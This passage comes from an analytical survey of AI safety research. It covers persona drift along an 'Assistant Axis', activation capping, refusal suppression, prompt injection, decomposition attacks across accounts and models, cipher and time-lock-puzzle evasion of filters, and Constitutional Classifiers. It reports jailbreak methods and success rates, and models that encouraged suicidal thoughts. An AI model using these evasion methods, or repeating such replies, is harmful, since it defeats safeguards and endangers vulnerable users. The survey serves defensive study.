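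The projection was lowest mostly after users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Bounded tasks, technical questions and practical how-to questions kept it high. The novelist and the distressed user from the earlier examples would therefore both move a model away from the assistant persona.

The text of a user's message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the projection of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. If so, drift builds up less than the mixture argument suggests, and an ordinary question can bring the assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen began as an insider-trading broker and gave unethical advice.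 After several requests for ordinary explanations, its projection had returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. But the researchers didn't analyze the previous position alongside the message, so they can't rule out that it also matters. Each message in a real conversation also depends on what came before.

In several simulated conversations, the replies became dangerous as the projection fell. Qwen called a user with growing delusions a pioneer, despite repeated mentions of a worried family. Llama first answered a distressed user cautiously, then claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. These cases were chosen as illustrations, with models playing the users, so they don't show how often this happens to real people.

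To measure the link with harm, Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 opening turns, each combining a role with an unrelated question, and followed every one with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening turn had moved a model from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it then gave harmful answers. Models near the assistant end rarely gave them. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis explained about 15 to 27% of the variation in harm.

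Much of the remaining variation came from the role itself. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures distance from the trained character, so it can show that a model is playing another role but not whether that role is dangerous. An alarm based on the projection alone would also interrupt harmless fiction.

None of the three models was at the frontier even in January 2026, and Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 frontier models from ten organisations for drift during coding sessions far longer than 15 turns, and its main example has 9,643 agent steps. Some models drifted substantially, so the stability of short coding chats doesn't carry over to long agent sessions. The drift mostly affected tone and how the models described themselves, and an exchange of about 78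 tokens largely restored the assistant's manner. Frontier developers rarely release their models' weights, so these results don't show whether the drift followed an Assistant Axis.

### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant can make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when their projection falls below a floor. For a given layer, the rule is

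*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and *τ* is the floor. If the projection is above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of *v* to bring it up to the floor.

In this example, the two-number direction (0.6, 0.8) from before is the Assistant Axis, with a floor of 5. The list (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so capping doesn't change it. The list (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is 3 below the floor. Capping adds three times the direction, or (1.8, 2.4), and the new list, (3.8, 3.4), has a projection of 5. Capping doesn't change the part of the list perpendicular to the axis, so the model keeps most of its information about the topic and the wording.

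Changing one layer had too little effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The researchers set the floor close to the ordinary assistant's average projection. Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched, but a fair share of ordinary replies probably fall below a floor that high and are shifted slightly too.

Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's own summary gives roughly 50%. Scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall. When the researchers replayed the delusion and suicide conversations with the same user messages but with capping, Qwen gave more measured answers and Llama recognised the signs of distress.

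If attacks on a model start with a success rate in the reported range of 65.3% to 88.5%, a 60% cut still leaves a rate of about 26% to 35%, many times the rate for the bare questions. The 60% figure may be optimistic, since Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor partly by how well they worked on these jailbreaks. They didn't report results against an attacker who knew about the cap. None of the four tests measured fiction or role-play, although requests for a particular voice are among those that lower the projection. Capping might therefore make a model worse at writing a convincing villain without affecting any of these scores.

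### The axis in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own runs. This is a good check on the calculation, though it used the same model and the same lists of roles and questions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs an axis between the assistant and other characters, using 40 neutral prompts that someone could plausibly address to either an assistant or a character such as a talking dog.

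Yoo and colleagues then computed an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. It averaged 0.846 for languages that are common on the web and 0.577 for the rarest. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference. Translation might explain some of it, because a language model translated all the prompts and no one checked the translations.

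The English floor for capping didn't transfer to any of the 30 other languages, because the ordinary assistant's average projection was already below it in all of them. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal state. The projection was lowest in the rarest languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model is already closer to role-playing in those languages and needs a smaller push to leave the assistant character. This might partly explain why requests in rare languages get past refusals. But activations also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to character, and a projection on the English axis can't separate those differences from a shift in character.

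They also steered Qwen during a role-play jailbreak, which they combined with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering towards the assistant reduced how often the model gave clear and useful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. This cut of about 55% is close to the effect of capping in the original study, which used different prompts and fewer languages. Although the axes may differ a lot in geometry, in this attack steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced only about 2 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one.

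### How persona affects refusal

A role-play jailbreak might work by pushing the activations backwards along the refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) tested a different explanation on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a compliant-persona direction, a refusal direction and an Assistant Axis. All three were close to perpendicular to one another, with similarities between -0.28 and 0.28. Steering towards the compliant persona should therefore have little direct effect on the activations along the refusal direction.

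It almost eliminated refusals in Llama anyway. The table shows how the model responded to 313 harmful prompts:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Steered towards the compliant persona | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, with the persona direction removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Same, with it removed two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
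| Same, with it removed four layers later | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Same, with a random direction removed | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Zhong and Li consider the recovery to 96.8% their strongest evidence that the persona controls whether a refusal appears. However, they added and removed the persona direction at the same layer, so the removal largely undid the change they had just made. The results for later layers are more informative. Removing the direction two layers later still restored most refusals, but removing it four layers later restored only about half, apparently because the change had by then spread to other parts of the activations.

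The researchers also tried to bring refusals back by adding the refusal direction. This failed at an early layer, but adding it at two later layers raised the refusal rate to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal and that the persona stops it from reaching the output. This would fit the separation that Zhao and colleagues found between recognising harm and refusing. But the early-layer test is hard to interpret, because Llama Guard classified about 98% of those replies as unsafe while a separate score showed almost no harmful information in them.

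Steering Qwen towards the compliant persona also reduced refusals, from 69.0% to 31.9%, though the effect was smaller. Many replies from both models were incoherent or only partly harmful, so the steering damaged more than refusal, whereas a successful jailbreak usually leaves the model fluent. The experiment makes it plausible that a persona can suppress refusals without acting directly on the refusal direction, but it doesn't show that role-play prompts do the same.

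### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

If all jailbreaks changed a model's activations in the same way, a developer could monitor that one change. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) offers some evidence of a shared change. In three models that take both images and text, successful jailbreaks, refused requests and harmless inputs had clearly separable activations. The activations for successful jailbreaks also shifted further along a common direction than those for refused requests.

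*TERM* (2026) reports a less uniform pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. On two-dimensional maps of the model's activations, the jailbreak families were spread over several regions, and some overlapped with harmless inputs. Such maps distort distances, and the paper presents them only as qualitative evidence. The two findings are also compatible, because attacks can share an average shift and still be widely scattered around it.

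The results for personas don't settle the question either. Lu and colleagues tested capping only on attacks that give the model another character, and a poem or a false claim about a security test may leave the model in its usual one. A decomposition attack probably does, because its parts tend to be bounded technical tasks, the kind of request that kept the models closest to the assistant in Lu and colleagues' conversations. An agent could complete every part with a projection well above the floor, and capping would then change nothing.

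## Whether a filter can tell intent from text

When an agent completes the harmless-looking parts of a forbidden task, neither its activations nor the wording of any part need look unusual. The harm depends on what the user plans to do with the results. A general argument starts from cases like this and concludes that filters can't be fully reliable:

1. A filter receives text, but not the facts outside the text that make it hostile.
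2. An honest sender and a hostile one can send the same text.
3. Blocking all the text that a hostile sender might use would cost honest users too much.

If all three premises are true, a filter that uses only the text has to make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about how locks fail, and ten of them are burglars. Blocking the question denies an answer to the 990 who aren't burglars, while allowing it helps the ten who are. More training can't help the filter tell the two groups apart, because their messages are identical.

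The argument shows only that some errors are unavoidable, and each of its premises has exceptions. The number of errors depends on how often honest and hostile users send the same message.

### Facts missing from the text

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email that followed up on a company restructuring, listed routine office tasks, and claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new-employee process, the attack worked in 50% of tests.

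Most of the email reads like ordinary office correspondence. The email is hostile because the authorisation was false, which a filter can't check from the text. OpenAI says filters that screen an agent's inputs usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, and compares catching them to detecting a lie or misinformation, "often without necessary context".

OpenAI gives no detection rates for such filters, and the 50% figure comes from one email and one user request. The email also gave a filter a clue that a jailbreak doesn't, because it addressed the reader's assistant. In LayerX's supposed security test, the missing fact was whether the network's owner had agreed to it.

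OpenAI described the same difficulty when it launched a trial of vetted access to its cybersecurity models in February 2026. Its example was the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a defender or from someone who has stolen the code.

### The same request with different motives

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs single queries with two motives, one harmless and one malicious. It calls a request ambiguous if it could reasonably be read either way depending on context. One query asks how to make a fire without matches, and in the harmless scenario the user is preparing for a camping trip.

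People often do reveal their motives, however. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains sets of three prompts about the same task: one with a benign purpose, one with a malicious purpose and one that could have either. Human annotators confirmed the intended reading for all the benign and malicious prompts, and for 97.8% of the ambiguous ones. A filter could learn to separate the benign prompts from the malicious ones, but it would mostly catch people who were careless or didn't expect a filter, because a malicious user can send the ambiguous version or claim the benign purpose.

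A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a filter can tell intent from text. For example, a filter that blocks every question about locks would stop burglars' questions along with everyone else's. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) tested malicious requests worded like legitimate ones, and a filter that read only the query blocked many of them. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate requests the same filter would block, so this apparent counterexample doesn't show that the filter could tell the two apart.

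The main exception to the second premise is content that is harmful no matter who asks for it. If nobody should get working instructions for a nerve agent, the filter doesn't have to determine whether the user is writing a novel or planning an attack. It only has to recognise the instructions, which an output filter can look for in the reply.

The user study in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* suggests that people treat some subjects this way. Participants judged seven requests written to look legitimate. About 66% were inclined to refuse the request related to bomb-making and 73% the one related to pornography, compared with 35% for a cyberattack and 14% for fraud. Each subject had only one request, so the wording may explain some of the difference. Still, a rule against the content itself seems much easier to defend for bombs than for fraud, because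 information about fraud also helps people protect themselves.

Developers also seem to consider only a fairly small amount of knowledge harmful no matter who asks for it. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset. Most of these questions were only adjacent to misuse, and the developer had evidently not trained the models to refuse them.

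### What false alarms cost

If 100 out of a million conversations are attacks, a filter that detects 90% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate catches 90 and misses ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

The table shows what would change this:

| Attacks per million | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
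|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Detecting every attack would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. For that share to reach about half, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, or attacks would have to become a hundred times more common.

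Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on what the developer does when a conversation is flagged. If it suspends accounts, it loses about 111 honest users for every attacker. If it sends flagged conversations to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, most of those users get a slightly worse answer. In this example, blocking is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least 111 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a conversation. An attack that gets help with a biological weapon easily does that much damage, but one that gets an insulting poem probably doesn't.

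An average rate can also hide where the false alarms fall. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, therefore separate honest requests for the same help that attackers want from all other honest requests:

overall false alarm rate = *π* · (rate for the similar requests) + (1 − *π*) · (rate for the others),

where *π* is the share of honest requests that are similar to attacks. If *π* is 1%, a filter that blocks half of the similar requests and 0.5% of the others has an overall rate of about 1%. Most users would hardly notice it, but a security engineer might find every second request blocked. OpenAI says one purpose of its vetted-access programme is to reduce "unnecessary friction" for legitimate security work, which suggests that its ordinary safeguards do get in the way.

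Over-blocking is acceptable in some narrow domains. A museum chatbot could answer only questions about opening hours and exhibits, and few visitors would mind if it refused the rest. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme version in which the provider approves every possible input and output in advance, so the model works like a large lookup table. This is safe only if the provider also checks what users could build by combining approved replies, and the paper warns that the number of combinations could make this check impractical.

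A general assistant can also have a strict filter for one especially dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, where a missed attack could do far more harm than many false alarms. The third premise is therefore strongest for general assistants and for subjects with many honest users, such as programming and security.

### More context and account history

The obvious reply to the first premise is to let the filter read more than a single message, including the whole conversation, the user's earlier requests, and what the provider knows about the account. A request for a password-testing tool looks more suspicious from an account that spent the previous hour asking about one particular bank than from a verified security company.

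This can work against attackers who leave the evidence in one session, but Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that attackers can split it across several. For example, a user can divide ransomware into functions that are harmless by themselves, request each in a separate session and assemble them afterwards. A filter that checks one session at a time never receives the other parts.

The attack works only if the user knows which parts to request and how to fit them together. Parts that are too small are useless. For example, a model will supply the letters of the alphabet, but someone who can arrange them into working malware doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

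Brown and colleagues measured how much user monitoring helps. They generated 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models couldn't answer. A weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, put these to a strong model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly and at most 18.7% under four kinds of jailbreak. Splitting the questions with GPT-5 as the strong model got 50.6% right. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far less, the best jailbreak did better than splitting. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were probably guesses.

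They then tested whether a filter could tell parts of refused questions from parts of similar questions that models normally answer. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The results for Llama Guard 3, one prompt at a time, were:

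| Llama Guard 3 | Jailbreak prompts | Parts of split questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on examples of these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training helped with both, but the parts remained harder to detect. Brown and colleagues then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. Account history therefore adds information, at least when the judge is capable enough to use it.

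An attacker can respond by asking many harmless questions between the harmful ones. This easily defeats a filter that checks only recent messages, because the harmful questions soon drop out of its window. A filter that keeps the most suspicious prompts works better, but Brown and colleagues found that enough harmless questions still raised the false alarm rate significantly. They also assumed that the provider could trace all the questions to one user.

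### Splitting a task across accounts

An attacker can spread requests across several accounts so that none has a suspicious history. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds that the attacker can also route parts of a task through different tools and outside agents, and that nobody can give a monitor a complete list of harmful goals.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes a monitor for this situation. It groups each new request with related requests from all other users, and a second model judges whether the group looks like one attack. This improved detection of attacks spread over many accounts, on which standard monitors did poorly. Standard monitors did catch essentially all attacks within a single context, at a false alarm rate of 5% per session. That rate is high, since it would mean about 50,000 false alarms in the example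 with a million conversations.

However, grouping similar requests doesn't show who sent them. If three accounts each request one of the three parts of a forbidden task, they might belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers on her own computer. The provider's records can be identical in both cases, so any filter that relies on them must make the same decisions in both. Sun and colleagues prove that reading the model's draft answers or activations doesn't help either, because the model calculates them from the same requests. This extends the second premise from single messages to a service's complete history.

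They also calculated the price of stopping such attacks. Suppose that ten honest users request each part in a way that the provider can't distinguish from the attacker's request. To be certain of stopping the attack, the filter must block all 11 requests for one of the parts, ten of them honest. If it does this only half the time, it blocks five honest requests on average and the attack succeeds half the time. More generally, if the attacker makes one attempt at each part,

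lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*, but never below zero,

where *B* is the average number of honest requests blocked and *D* is the number the filter would have to block to stop every attack. In the example, *D* is ten.

To measure this, Sun and colleagues built 91 forbidden programming tasks with a total of 365 parts, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They first considered an ideal filter with full information about what each request provides. When every honest request came from a new account, stopping all the attacks required blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. When honest requests came from accounts the service already recognised and attacks came from new ones, it required blocking only 0.8%. Account history can therefore help a lot, but only if honest users have a history and attackers don't.

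Retries removed most of this advantage. In the favourable case, the attack success rate rose to 37% when the attacker could try each part twice, and to 92% when she could try each part sixteen times. She also learned from each refusal which kinds of request and account the filter blocked.

Sun and colleagues then tested eight practical filters, a privileged one that knew what each request provided, and a baseline with no defence. They allowed a filter to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, the most effective filter within these limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. On unfamiliar families of tasks, the same method reduced the first-attempt success rate to 2.5%, but only by blocking 65% of the harmless requests for the same parts.

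The test's design partly explains these failures. Sun and colleagues assigned the attacker's role at random among matching requests, so no filter could have identified it from the records. They did this because several filters had appeared to recognise the harmless requests almost perfectly. The filters were responding to a 162-character introduction that all the harmless requests shared. Once the researchers deleted it, the filters did about as well as chance.

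The experiments therefore measure the tradeoff between stopping attackers and helping honest users when both make the same requests, but they don't measure how often this happens on a real service. The results also depend heavily on the number of honest users. When there was only one harmless request for each of the attacker's, the best filter within the limits reduced first-attempt success to about 40% on the unfamiliar tasks, though the success rate rose to 84% with five attempts. The tasks were synthetic, and all concerned programming.

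The result no longer applies if the provider has independent evidence of who is asking, or if new accounts and retries cost enough to limit their number. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes one source of such evidence. Applicants for the company's less restricted cybersecurity tools must supply identification and information about their professional use. OpenAI does not expect this to prevent all misuse, since a verified professional can still lie about a particular job.

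### Splitting a task across models

An attacker can also keep the malicious part of a task away from the provider. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined a capable model that refuses malicious requests with a weaker one that mostly doesn't. The capable model did the difficult, harmless work, and the weaker model then made it malicious.

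One experiment used language models to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a sound program and Llama 2 70B added the flaw, which succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Claude never succeeded alone, and Llama alone succeeded in about 2 to 3% of cases, depending on whether it did the task in one step or two. The benefit of adding Claude varied widely between models. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain.

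These models are old, but the problem for a filter doesn't depend on their age. Jones and colleagues point out that the attack circumvented no safeguard, because Claude received an ordinary programming question and answered it properly. Anthropic would have found nothing malicious even in a complete record of the user's requests to Claude.

More context therefore weakens the first premise but doesn't remove it. A filter with more context should catch many people who use one account and don't plan around monitoring. But if someone splits a task across accounts or models, the filter again has no information about where the answers go, which is the fact that matters.

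### A theorem on prompt filters

In the cases so far, the text or records are identical for honest and hostile users. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter can also fail when a prompt does contain evidence of an attack, because finding that evidence takes too much computation. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

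The best-known puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step:

solution = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

where *r* is the starting number, *t* is the number of squarings and *n* is the product of two prime numbers. Take *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77. The ten steps give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the ten squarings. She calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. By Euler's theorem, 2⁴ gives the same answer as all ten squarings, which is 16. With a number this small, anyone could find the factors or notice that the results repeat, but factoring a number hundreds of digits long is impractical. Without the factors, as far as anyone knows, there is no quicker way than doing the squarings one after another, and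 extra computers don't help.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking prompt. Their method relies on the random choice of tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, a coin flip can decide between them, and anyone who knows the probabilities can work out the result from the chosen token. A long text therefore records many coin flips. When the probabilities are unequal, their method carries leftover randomness forward to later tokens, so that a reader can still recover it.

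The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. She then turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string that looks random, and uses that string in place of random coin flips to generate an ordinary prompt, such as a fluent question about gardening. The model in the proof recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

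A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle or detect that a prompt contains one. If it could distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones, it could also distinguish the string from random bits, and the proof assumes that no program with so little time can do that.

The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of generating attacks on it that no much faster prompt filter can distinguish from the harmless prompts. It depends on these conditions:

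- Time-lock puzzles exist, as do one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Cryptographers commonly assume both, but nobody has proved either.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's developers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't use the model's weights or internal numbers when it runs.
- The filter has to accept most of the harmless prompts, which rules out the trivial solution of blocking everything.

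The second condition matches current practice. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, because a larger filter would add cost and delay. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), also argued that a filter as powerful as the model would be pointless, since one could use the filter as the model. That conclusion seems hasty, because a developer might well run a second copy of a model to check the first and pay roughly double for it.

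### The result on output filters

Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for output filters, which applies even though these filters receive both the prompt and the reply, and even if they have more computing time than the model. In their proof, the model's reply looks ordinary but contains something harmful, hidden behind a puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve. The harm appears only later, when the outside world has in effect done the computation.

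This result applies only when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build if harmful replies are easy to tell from harmless ones. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a filter that looks for a recognisable recipe for a nerve agent.

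Glukhov and colleagues had already given a simpler argument against output filters. If a user can get a model to encode its reply, any innocent-looking reply could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that blocks every possible disguise must block every reply. This argument requires the model to follow the encoding instructions and the user to know how to decode the result. Ball and colleagues' argument doesn't require such an arrangement, because anyone willing to do the computation can recover the hidden content.

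### What the theorems don't show

Ball and colleagues built the vulnerable model for the proof. It searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds, which no developer would want. They call this behaviour "stylized", and in the 2025 version they conceded that it might be "contrived". They argue that an outside filter should work for every model, so one counterexample disproves a general guarantee. This is correct, but it doesn't show that filters must fail on GPT-6 Astra or any other model in use.

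The theorem shows that a filter can't always make up for having far less computing power than the model it protects. It doesn't explain why semantic jailbreaks such as poems or role-play get past filters, because the visible meaning of the prompt plays no part in the attack it describes. Rewording the prompt would normally destroy the hidden string.

An experiment by Ball and colleagues illustrates this with ordinary ciphers. They sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the originals and between 66% and 88% of the encoded versions, depending on the cipher. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the originals and between 78% and 92% of the encoded versions. These figures don't measure whether the model could decode the prompts that passed, and a prompt it can't decode is useless to an attacker. The paper gives only two examples of that step, both with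 Gemini 2.5 Flash. A larger filter could learn to decode these ciphers, so the experiment shows a weakness of two small filters, not the limit in the theorem.

The theorem on prompt filters doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle too. The 2025 version extends the result to some stronger filters, but only if the model cooperates with attackers, for example by sharing a secret key with them.

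The theorems also don't exclude a filter with access to the model's internals. The model in the first proof has to decrypt the harmful request before obeying it, so a monitor in the right place inside the model could read the decrypted request without solving any puzzle. Ball and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor needs access to a model's internals, such as its weights, because testing only its inputs and outputs isn't enough.

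## Training models and classifiers to recognise harm in unfamiliar forms

Ball and colleagues' limit on output filters doesn't apply when harmful replies are easy to recognise. This suggests training a filter on the content a developer wants to keep from users, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, rather than on the form of the attack. A poem, a role-play and a false claim about one's job are very different attacks, but if all three are meant to get the same instructions, the replies have to contain much the same information.

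A filter has to recognise harmful information even when it appears in another language, in a dialogue or under substitute names. Wei and colleagues found that safety-trained models can understand some forms of text in which they have not learned to refuse harmful requests, and a filter can have a similar gap. Developers try to close it by training the filter on the same content in many forms.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

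*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic trained this way, one for the model's input and one for its output. The developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, while the allowed content includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed content, the filters would probably block too much ordinary chemistry.

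A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes refusals. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, sometimes several at once. A language model also invents new attacks, including some that take several turns, from descriptions of known ones. Finally, the developers add ordinary harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

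The resulting data contains the same request in different forms, all with the same label. If a blunt question, its French translation and a paraphrase are all labelled "harmful", the classifier has to learn what they have in common, which is mostly their subject.

The input classifier reads the prompt. It also learns to block requests for an answer in code, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier. The output classifier can't wait for the complete reply, since users expect text to appear as the model writes it. At each token, it therefore estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the reply when this estimate passes a threshold. In training, it minimises

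loss = *λ* · (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(harmful | first *t* tokens)), summed over every *t*,

where *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The next-token loss keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text, and *λ* sets how much that counts.

Later in training, the developers replace each estimate with the highest one so far, which matches how the classifier works in use. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the reply stops at the second token, so the lower estimate for the third token has no effect.

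### Two sets of results from two systems

A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon.

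About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours in total. They knew how the system worked and learned which of their first answers had counted. None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nine reports answered more than six questions in at least that much detail, and none answered more than five in full detail.

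However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable in a product. The test shows that classifiers can withstand determined attackers if the developer accepts a very high rate of false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues then reran a sample of the testers' prompts on four setups:

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
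| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| Same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think the testers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. If so, the classifiers made attackers ask for something less useful. Many of the most successful reports also gained points through harmless rewording or very long answers, so they were probably less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

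The better-known figures come from a later system, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers refused 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. Sharma and colleagues used the same method to cover the prototype's wider range of weapons, and that version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

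The red-teamers never directly attacked this lower-overhead system, which has 0.38% extra refusals, so their thousands of hours of testing don't show that it can withstand people who study it.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer harmless text, which hid it from the input classifier. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier didn't receive.

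These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this type. An attacker would so get noticeably worse help, though the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that another disguise might reduce the model's performance less.

The first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the system's compute use by about 50%. Anthropic then added a first check that uses less compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. Since the first check doesn't block anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

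In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the activations the model computes anyway:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*W* · activations + *b*),

where *W* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe might also catch a request that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway, a separation that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. OpenAI is developing similar activation classifiers, which Kumari reports can interrupt a reply or block an agent's use of tools.

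Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two replies might start with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ), summed over all positions *s*,

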